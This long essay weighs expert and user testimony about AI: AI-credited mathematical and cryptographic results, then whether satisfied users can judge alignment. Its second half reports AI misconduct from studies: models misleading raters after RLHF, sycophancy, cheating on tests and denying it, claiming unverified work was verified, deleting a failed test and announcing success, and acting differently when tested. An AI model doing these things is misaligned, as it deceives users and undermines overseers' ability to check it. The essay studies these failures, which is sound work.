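The people best able to find hidden errors in a study are often those who have done the same research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the original authors to grade the agents' papers. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't have looked them up or memorised them.

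Kirgis and colleagues chose this method partly because they distrust blind peer review, which they consider overstretched and too dependent on chance. The researchers who wrote the original papers already knew which experiments the question needed and what a good answer might look like, whereas an ordinary reviewer would have had to work that out from the agent's account.

The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. A reviewer who saw only the finished paper could have missed the abandoned aims, because papers rarely list the questions their authors gave up on.

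Using judges with this extra knowledge meant giving up blinding. They knew that AI had written the papers, and after months on the same question they may have favoured their own way of answering it. They also judged only two papers, and the agents date from mid-2026. Still, the rejections deserve more weight than an expert verdict alone, because Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews along with the agents' code and logs, so other researchers can check whether the criticisms were fair.

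## Mathematicians and cryptographers whose claims could be checked

The researchers who rejected the AI agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, and outsiders still have to decide whether their criticisms were fair. Judging a mathematical proof depends less on opinion, because anyone with the training can follow it step by step and a computer can often check it too. In autumn 2026, AI was credited with three results that had eluded experts for years, and a sceptic can check each one without trusting the people who announced it.

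### The cheapest network

Suppose a company wants to link 1,000 towns by cable. It knows what each possible link would cost and wants the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns, which computer scientists call a minimum spanning tree. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites work on the problem from as early as 1926. Finding the tree is easy, so researchers competed to find it faster. Any method has to look at every possible link, so no method can do better than linear time, in which doubling the number of links doubles the work.

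By the mid-1990s, researchers had a linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, but it relied on random choices. The best proven bound for an algorithm without random choices, from 2000, exceeded linear time by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build. The gap had no practical importance, but it remained open until *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) closed it in November.

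The three computer scientists wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as their colleague Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the scientists' own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Their result covers every possible network, so running the algorithm on sample networks wouldn't confirm it, and a sceptic has to read the proof.

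### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list (−8, −3, 1, 5, 7), for example, −8, 1 and 7 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. A second problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. The textbook method for this takes about n³ steps for n places.

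For decades nobody could lower either exponent, so theorists adopted two working assumptions, the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, which hold that neither can be lowered. They then showed that many other problems could be solved faster only if 3SUM or APSP could, which explained why nobody had found faster algorithms for those problems either.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For 3SUM, that would save about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers, and halving the steps would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures ignore the algorithm's overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The result matters because researchers had built a large body of theory on the assumption that it was impossible.

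Both problems can be translated into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. A method from 1982 breaks such a multiplication into many small ones. The new algorithm does only the small multiplications that the needed entries depend on. The needed entries share most of these, so this saves a lot of work, which wasn't obvious in advance. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches without success.

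The two academics credit the discovery to Claude. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard to solve. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, producing 16 million tokens (word fragments) in a session with no human input. In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with the academics under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They simplified and strengthened it, connected it to known results and extended it to other problems.

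Sceptics can check the main results with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. An Anthropic model wrote the Lean version, but nobody has to trust that model, because a faulty step would fail the check. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, which is much less work than checking the proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed in the same month.

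### Where the curve seeds came from

Much internet encryption uses elliptic curves, a type of equation, and many systems use the same few standard curves. The American standards agency NIST published its curves in 2000. Each comes from a 20-byte number called a seed, which a scrambling function turns into part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness.

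According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had scrambled a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023. That year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the original sentences (Valsorda, *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

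In October 2026, Claude took less than half an hour to work out that the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, not from sentences. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes how he wrote his own version of the procedure and got the published seeds. If you start the generator with 872952608, the clock reading for 14:50:08 UTC on 30 August 1997, the 2,688th candidate is the seed of the curve P-384.

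Coincidence can be ruled out. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda's list goes no further than the 7,026th candidate for any second, so there are about 440 billion candidates in all. Since there are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, the chance of a given seed turning up by luck is less than one in 10³⁶.

The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain, and nobody knows why the others were left out. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had chosen freely among these seeds and all the clock times in 1997 and 1998, it would have had only about a billion options. That is far too few for the kind of rigging critics had proposed.

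### Why this testimony is strong

Experts are often wrong about whether somebody has solved a famous problem. In 2019, Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed ten years earlier, but the proof turned out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that AI has now proved the conjecture. A false claim about such a problem attracts people keen to find the mistake, and checking a proof takes far less time than finding one. A claim that survives this scrutiny is therefore much more likely to be true than a doctor's or programmer's estimate that nobody can check.

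Many people had tried and failed for decades to solve the spanning tree problem, so it would probably have stayed unsolved without AI, at least in the short run.

The result on the seeds is weaker evidence of ability than the other two, although experts had also failed to solve that problem. Once someone suspects that the seeds came from a particular generator started with the clock time, and is right about the generator, a computer can try every second in a two-year period. People had spent their time trying sentences because an insider remembered the seeds being made that way.

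Khanna and colleagues also spoke against their own interest, giving up most of the credit for an algorithm that would have been a highlight of any theorist's career. Vassilevska Williams announced that the APSP hypothesis was false, although she had done much of the work that made it important. She and Alman still regard the result as a success for their field, because the connections it had established between problems allowed one new algorithm to be applied to many others.

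### Correct results and disputed credit

Checking a result can show that it is correct, but not whether AI supplied the ideas. Valsorda's program would produce the same seeds if a person had thought of the clock. His post names ten people at Anthropic who "solved the riddle" and never mentions Claude, whereas Anthropic's headline credits Claude. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee who posed the problem didn't mention the theory about sentences. That may have helped, since the theory was wrong. But one of the ten, Steve Weis, had already investigated the mystery, and only a full record of the session could show how much anyone's knowledge shaped it.

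Alman and Vassilevska Williams know that they didn't devise the algorithm they received, but they weren't present when Claude found it. The claim that nobody helped Claude must therefore come from Anthropic, which benefits from it. It is probably still true, because anyone who had refuted two famous hypotheses would have had every reason to say so. Khanna and colleagues are better witnesses to whether anyone helped, because they were reporting on their own work.

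Human intervention described as "minimal" can still include a lot of direction. In July, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude to find improved attacks on two encryption methods, HAWK and a weakened form of AES (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). It also published the researchers' prompts, some of which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. In one, the researcher complains that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In others, the researcher refuses to let Claude switch to a different target and insists on a result worth publishing. None of the quoted prompts contains any mathematics, but without them Claude might have produced a weaker result.

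The term "AI-assisted" does not capture differences of this kind. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning tree paper, acknowledges only that two OpenAI models assisted with some proofs and with the writing, a much smaller claim than Khanna and colleagues make. Readers have some reason to ask for details, since several of the research contributions that Anthropic's staff attributed to a model turned out to be smaller when the company looked into them.

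### Successes without a denominator

A single checked proof can show that AI is able to solve an open problem, but not how often it succeeds. Suppose one company tries its model on 25 open problems and solves 20, while another tries 2,000 and solves 20. Their announcements could look identical, although the first model succeeds 80% of the time and the second 1%. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once on 6 October. That is a very large number, but nobody can calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many problems the company tried.

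The cost of a successful result also includes the cost of failed attempts. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost of the July attacks at about $100,000 each. The session that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis may have been far cheaper. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, 16 million tokens would cost $800. But if only one session in 100 produced a result like this, each result would cost $80,000, and people would also have to sort through the other 99 sessions.

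Somebody also chose the problems, and famous open problems suit AI because they are precisely stated, have a large published literature and come with a clear test of success. Claude wasn't even asked to refute the 3SUM hypothesis, and missing it wouldn't have counted as a failure. Most professionals can't pick their tasks this way, because a patient or a client brings the problem to them. The mathematician Sang-il Oum has a different objection to research that tries AI on masses of problems and reports the few it solves. He worries that it will turn mathematics into a wasteland, according to comments quoted by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*.

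### The best answer and the usual answer

A system that fails nearly every time can still be extremely useful if its answers are quick to check. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will reject the failed ones. A nurse who asks the same system for a drug dose, however, needs the first answer to be right.

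A high score doesn't show how dependable a model is if it answered each question only once. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and gets 15 wrong, for a score of 97%. If it always fails on the same 15, users can rely on it for the other 485. If its mistakes are random, it will get about 71 of the 500 wrong at least once in five tries.

Small error rates add up in this way even if the errors are random. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try will get five in a row right only about 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance but not its worst.

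### What the Fields medallists conceded

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of open problems as a benchmark. In the text, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". This is stronger evidence of ability than a company's announcement, because the medallists understand the problems and were criticising the companies.

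The medallists deny that solving problems is the goal. In the past, solving a famous problem usually required a new idea, which others then explained and simplified until students could learn it. A solution was therefore a good sign that mathematicians understood something new. They argue that companies now pursue solutions for their own sake. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the declaration, also reports their complaint that some companies rush out solutions before anyone has extracted the new ideas or cited the earlier work that the solutions rely on.

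Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the standards for understanding have always changed. Some accepted human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and a "village of mathematicians" could interpret AI's proofs too (Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026)). Nguyen works for a company that the declaration criticises, but the 3SUM paper supports him, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote Claude's algorithm so that non-experts could follow it. They left out slightly faster versions that were much more complicated.

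That work takes people and time, and AI now produces proofs much faster than people can absorb them. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line per second, without a break, would take about 200 days.

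OpenAI's October results included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The AI's proof has a Lean certificate, but she found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She could truthfully say that AI had solved the problem, even though she didn't yet understand the solution.

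## Whether satisfied professionals can tell that an AI system is aligned

No method can certify that an AI system is aligned the way a computer can check a proof, so many professionals rely on experience. For example, an accountant might use an AI assistant every day for a year, find it helpful, never catch it in a lie, and conclude that it reliably does what she wants, even when she isn't checking. She knows accounting and has seen thousands of the system's answers. But her experience supports her conclusion only to the extent that such a year would be more likely with an aligned system than with a misaligned one.

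AI companies also argue from experience. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, arguments about training and the results of alignment tests. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. Similarly, a year of good work gives the accountant decent evidence against a system that misbehaves everywhere, but much weaker evidence against one that misbehaves only where she can't see it.

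### Why good work fits several explanations

Very different systems can give a user the same experience.

| How the system behaves | Work the user can easily check | Work she can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she intends | Good | Good, and it reports its failures |
| Produces whatever she will approve of | Good | Looks good but is sometimes wrong |
| Works properly when a check seems likely | Good | Depends on whether a check seems likely |
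| Works properly except in rare situations | Good | Good until a rare situation arises |

Most of what the accountant knows about her AI system comes from work she could check, and the four systems look alike on that work. If she had no other evidence, her statement that "it has always been helpful and honest" would have a likelihood ratio of 1. In practice she sometimes happens to find an error in work she hadn't planned to check, so the ratio is somewhat higher.

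Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, so a system could realistically end up producing whatever people approve of. This training rewards correct work when the raters are right, but it also rewards mistakes that fool them. A model can therefore become good at producing convincing errors even if nobody intended it and the model has no plan to deceive.

### When approval and correctness separate

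Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard way of training a model on people's approval. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers, some from before this training and some from after. The tasks were programming problems and questions about a long text, all with known solutions.

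Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of right answers and, before training, 40% of wrong ones. She is then 2.25 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. If training raises the 40% to 64%, that ratio falls to about 1.4, although she is as careful as before.

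That experiment used small models that are long out of date, and the evaluators were in a hurry. It shows that training on approval can have this effect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in current products.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a simpler way to win approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found an even bigger problem for relying on user testimony in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Their participants thought that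 chatbots that agreed with them about politics were unbiased and that chatbots that challenged them were highly biased.

These participants were ordinary people talking about quarrels and politics. A lawyer told that her weak contract is excellent may recognize the flattery, because she knows what a good contract looks like. But she probably believes flattery most readily when she is unsure of her work, which is also when she most needs an honest answer.

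OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people so much. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the users who tried the update before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable numbers. The experts' unease turned out to be better evidence, because they had been looking for odd behaviour, whereas the users had only shown which version they preferred.

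### Moral advice that people rate above an ethicist's

People sometimes prefer an AI system's moral judgment to a human's, which may seem to suggest that the system is aligned. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In a 2024 experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, people who didn't know the source also preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to those written by humans.

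These ratings measure how good the advice seems to a reader. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so "more correct" can only mean that the raters agreed with the advice more, and a model trained on approval should do well by that standard. The advice may be excellent, but that would only show that the model is capable of writing good moral advice, not that it behaves accordingly. An advice columnist can write wisely about honesty and still cheat on her taxes, and her readers couldn't tell from the column.

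The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models examined by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took banned shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. When testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI used another language model to detect the cheating, and it may have missed some, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. So a user who asks a system whether it followed the rules can't accept a reassuring answer without checking it.

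### Failures that a user can miss

For the system card of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses by its own staff in 2026. Claude read the transcripts and flagged clear problems and mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then sorted them into groups and described one example from each of these five:

| Problem | Uses | Share of 886 |
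|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one of the 41 cases, an engineer asked the model to watch a new software release. The model reported that the release looked healthy, but it was searching for only one type of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. An hour later it still reported no reason to switch the release off. In one of the 16, the model described a revised revenue report as "verified end-to-end" without running it. The user ran the report straight away, and it failed.

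In three of the five examples, the user's own test or question exposed an error. This doesn't show that users catch 60% of such failures. Anthropic chose the examples partly because they were easy to understand, and a user's complaint in the transcript makes a failure easier for Claude to find. A false claim that fooled the user may have fooled Claude too, so the 16 could well be an undercount.

A report can also be misleading when most of its sentences are true. The research organisation Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method it had never seen, and that Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical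 training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

Fable 5's transcript describes its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work those methods drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A manager who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing to correct. The researchers found the problem because they had the transcripts and knew what a real improvement looked like.

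How often professionals encounter such failures varies widely between workplaces. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to search 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. The judge found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. The models, users and tasks all differed between the two groups, so we can't tell from these figures why the rates differed. But an engineer at Transluce could honestly report that coding agents don't oversell their work, and her report would be a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere.

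Users can't see some of the evidence about whether a model is aligned. Anthropic examined activity inside Mythos 5's network and found cases in which the model fabricated information while that activity indicated that fabrication was undesirable. In other cases, the model was polite to a user while its internal activity marked the user as abusive. The user in such cases sees only a plausible claim or a polite answer. Researchers are still learning how to interpret internal activity, so these findings don't prove what was going on in the model.

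### What "I saw nothing wrong" is worth

Suppose a system fails in a share p of tasks, and a user notices each failure with probability d. If the tasks are independent, the chance that she notices no failures in n tasks is

(1 − pd)ⁿ

Two real systems can supply the failure rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 was 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. So one system cheats about five times as often as the other. After 100 tasks, a user's clean record distinguishes them as follows:

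| Chance of noticing each failure | Nothing noticed if p = 4.1% | Nothing noticed if p = 0.8% | Likelihood ratio for the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 45% | 29 |
| 25% | 36% | 82% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 81% | 96% | 1.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A user who notices a quarter of failures still has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 tasks with the worse system. She is only 2.3 times as likely to report seeing nothing wrong with the better system, so her report would raise a listener's belief that she has that system from 50% to 70%.

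More experience helps a lot if a professional has a real chance of noticing each failure. With the same 25% chance, the ratio is about 63 after 500 tasks. More experience helps much less if the failures she misses are of a kind she would always miss, because further tasks won't reveal them. This happens, for example, when a doctor adopts the machine's answer and no longer has her own to compare it with.

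The calculation also assumes that failures are equally easy to notice in both systems, which may not be true. Suppose the system that fails in 4.1% of tasks hides its failures so well that the user notices only 5% of them, while the system that fails in 0.8% reports every failure. The user would see nothing wrong 81% of the time with the worse system and 45% of the time with the better one. Seeing no failures would therefore be evidence, by a ratio of 1.8 to 1, that the user has the worse system.

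Fable 5.2's explanations of its own work nearly misled an independent tester. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how an automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice suspected that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misstated numbers in its own code, which hid what the solutions really did. The tester's job is to catch models cheating, and the grader had already flagged these runs. A busy accountant with no such warning would probably have believed the model.

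### Why test rates are not rates for ordinary work

The 4.1% and 0.8% are useful for the arithmetic, but the accountant can't infer from them how often either system will fail her, because Gray Swan averaged the results of 25 scenarios that it wrote to see whether agents would cheat. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Similar situations may arise in the accountant's own work every day or almost never.

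Both the rates and the rankings of models vary between scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests, but on peralice's unfinished benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The tracker's figures are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the likelihood ratio of 2.3 would fall to 1.1 if the true rate were at the low end or rise to 5.9 if it were at the high end.

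A system may also behave better in a test than at work. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added one line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

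Anthropic's measurements also suggest that a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, activity inside the network linked that awareness to a choice the model made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how the choices changed. Without that information, nobody can say how far the audit's results apply to ordinary use. A test may overstate how often a system fails at work if it is built around temptation, or understate it if the system recognises the test.

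This gives professionals' experience some value that tests lack, because their tasks are real and nobody has to make them look realistic.

### What practitioners do catch

Professionals are good at catching failures that involve things they know about. The engineer with the faulty release correctly doubted the model's claim that an alert belonged to the incident, since timestamps showed that the alert had fired before the release. People also know what they asked for, so they can tell when a system has misread an instruction or done something nobody authorised. Pilot users of Mythos 5 complained that it stopped complex tasks early for no clear reason, wrote densely, and occasionally acted on an approval that no one had given. They also reported that earlier versions broke explicit constraints. Anthropic's measurements didn't confirm every complaint, but it found no serious contradiction between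 the complaints and its tests.

A complaint is also stronger evidence than a clean record. With the two failure rates above and a 25% chance of noticing each failure, a user will notice at least one failure in 100 tasks 64% of the time with the worse system and 18% of the time with the better one. A complaint is therefore 3.5 times as likely with the worse system, while a clean record is only 2.3 times as likely with the better one. A complaint that includes the deleted file or the false message is stronger still, because other people can check it.

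Not everyone who works with AI is impressed by it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, including two that topped its index of AI capabilities. This finding is more about competence than alignment, but people with such strict standards are also more likely to notice a false claim.

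Pooling reports from many users can reveal rare failures that any one user would probably miss. Suppose a system does something alarming in one task in 10,000, and users notice a quarter of such cases. Someone who does 100 tasks has a 0.25% chance of noticing a failure. Among 1,000 such users, there is a 92% chance that at least one will notice. Users also run into situations that testers did not imagine and so could not test.

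*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the incidents. The largest named category is overeagerness, with 43% of reports, and 17% involve destructive actions. Only 45 reports concern tampering with tests, and 15 concern hidden backdoors. Those problems may be rarer, but users are also far more likely to notice deleted files than a quietly weakened test. The collection can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

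Reviewing complete records avoids relying on what users happened to notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth because it hadn't realised that another set of transcripts also involved internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious as these.

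## Study designs that make practitioner reports informative

The table compares what professionals said in the main cases with the best check anyone has made of it.

| Who reported | What they reported | What the check found | Did they agree? | Feature that best explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians compared with formulas | No formula could match their judgment | Formulas better in 64 studies, clinicians in 8, level in 64 | No | Feedback: they saw few of their own misses |
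| Radiologists shown a wrong AI rating | Their own rating of the image | 20% to 46% of ratings correct | Often not | Blinding: they saw the AI's answer first |
| Developers in early 2025 | AI cut their time by 20% | AI increased it by 19% | No | Feedback: they did each task only once |
| Developers in the follow-up | Some refused to work without AI | Savings of 18% and 4%, both compatible with zero | Unclear | Selection: the keenest users and tasks were missing |
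| Kenyan clinicians | All 36 who answered said care improved | Fewer errors in the records, no clear change in recovery | Partly | Feedback: they rarely learned who recovered |
| Physicians with AI scribes | Less strain, less time on notes | Small time savings in the logs | Partly | Feedback: they could feel strain better than minutes |
| Anthropic staff | About four times as productive | Nobody timed them, but some claimed contributions shrank when checked | Unknown | Interest: they were rating their own product |
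| Editors comparing peer reviews | Preferred Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgments | Claude made fewer false claims | Yes | Blinding: they didn't know AI was involved |
| Theorists with new algorithms | AI supplied the main ideas | Proofs that others can check | Yes on correctness, less certain on credit | Checkability |
| Early users of a GPT-4o update | They seemed to like it | OpenAI withdrew it for flattery | No | Checkability: flattery is hard to spot from the inside |

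Expertise doesn't explain why some reports held up and others didn't. The developers and the theorists were all experts in their own fields, but the theorists published a proof, while the developers gave an estimate. The last column is a judgment after the fact, because the cases differ in several ways at once. For instance, the editors didn't know the source and also had little to gain from either answer. The column is useful mainly because researchers can plan for each feature it lists when they design a study.

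### Supplying the comparison that the professional never saw

The easiest improvement is to have practitioners record how long they expect each task to take without AI before they start it, which takes a few minutes per task. The outcome then can't influence their estimates. These forecasts also make a trial more precise. If they correlate with actual times at 0.6, about as well as the developers' forecasts did in 2025, they account for 36% of the variation in those times (0.6²), so a trial of 64 tasks with forecasts is about as precise as one of 100 tasks without them. But forecasts of how much AI will help are no more reliable than recollections of how much it helped, and the developers got both wrong.

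Random assignment replaces a professional's estimate of AI's effect with a comparison of work done with and without AI. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, which let developers hold back the tasks they didn't want to do without it. A study can instead assign each person at random to use AI for everything or for nothing. METR thinks developers would then hold back fewer tasks, but more people would decline to take part, since half of those who sign up would lose AI completely.

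Randomising by person is also less precise. Suppose 50 developers do 16 tasks each. The lengths of one developer's tasks have a standard deviation of two hours, and the developers' average task lengths have a standard deviation of one hour.

| Coin flip | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Per task | √(2² × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.14 hours |
| Per person | √((1² + 2²/16) × (1/25 + 1/25)) = 0.32 hours |

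The second design would need 250 developers instead of 50 to match the precision of the first. It may still be the better choice when using AI on one task changes how people do the next, as it may have done for the Polish endoscopists.

Both designs get more expensive as AI improves, because somebody has to do the work without it. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without costs $100 in the AI group and $1,000 in the group without it. METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out.

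Giving everyone the same task stops participants from choosing their own. It also stops people with AI from switching to different work, as some developers in the follow-up said they did. But a task invented for a study is less realistic because it is unfamiliar to everyone. AI may help most with unfamiliar code, so a fixed task could overstate how much AI helps a professional on her own project. A company could reduce this problem by drawing tasks at random from last year's records and giving them to staff who know the project but hadn't worked on those tasks.

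### Keeping the professional's judgment separate

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's will notice if she adopts its answer. Doing this for every patient would use up much of the time the AI saves, but doing it for a randomly chosen one in ten would be enough to learn from.

In the earlier example, a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a system is right in 95%. They disagree on about 23 of every 100 cases, and the system is right in 19 of those. Only these 23 cases need to be checked for the correct answer, because in the other 77 the doctor and the system are both right or both wrong. The split of 19 to 4 accounts for the whole 15-point difference in accuracy. If another doctor settles the disagreements, she shouldn't know which diagnosis came from the AI.

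That comparison shows who is more accurate, but not whether the doctor would catch the system's mistakes in ordinary use. A hospital can test this by planting errors. If it slips 40 known mistakes into AI-written drafts and she corrects ten, she catches about 25% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 41%. If she also reported six genuine mistakes over the same period, the best estimate is that there were 24 (6 ÷ 0.25) and she missed 18.

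The estimate of 24 depends on the planted mistakes being about as hard to spot as the real ones, and it is easy to invent mistakes that are too obvious. Planting them in live work is risky, because somebody has to catch every one the doctor misses before it reaches a patient. Doctors who know about the exercise will also probably read more carefully than usual.

### Blind ratings and complete logs

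Timing a task doesn't measure the quality of the result. Some developers in METR's follow-up said the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they added, depended on whether they could use AI. A reviewer who doesn't know which work involved AI can judge whether those differences matter.

The best reviewers are often hard to blind because they know the problem so well. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Each hypothesis was either reworded from the scientist's own paper or proposed by an AI based on that paper. The researchers also asked whether the rewordings were accurate, and only 1.4% of scientists called them hallucinations. These raters have worked on the question, but a scientist may well recognise her own idea in any wording. A study of this kind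 should also ask raters to guess each hypothesis's source, then check whether their preference holds when they guess wrong.

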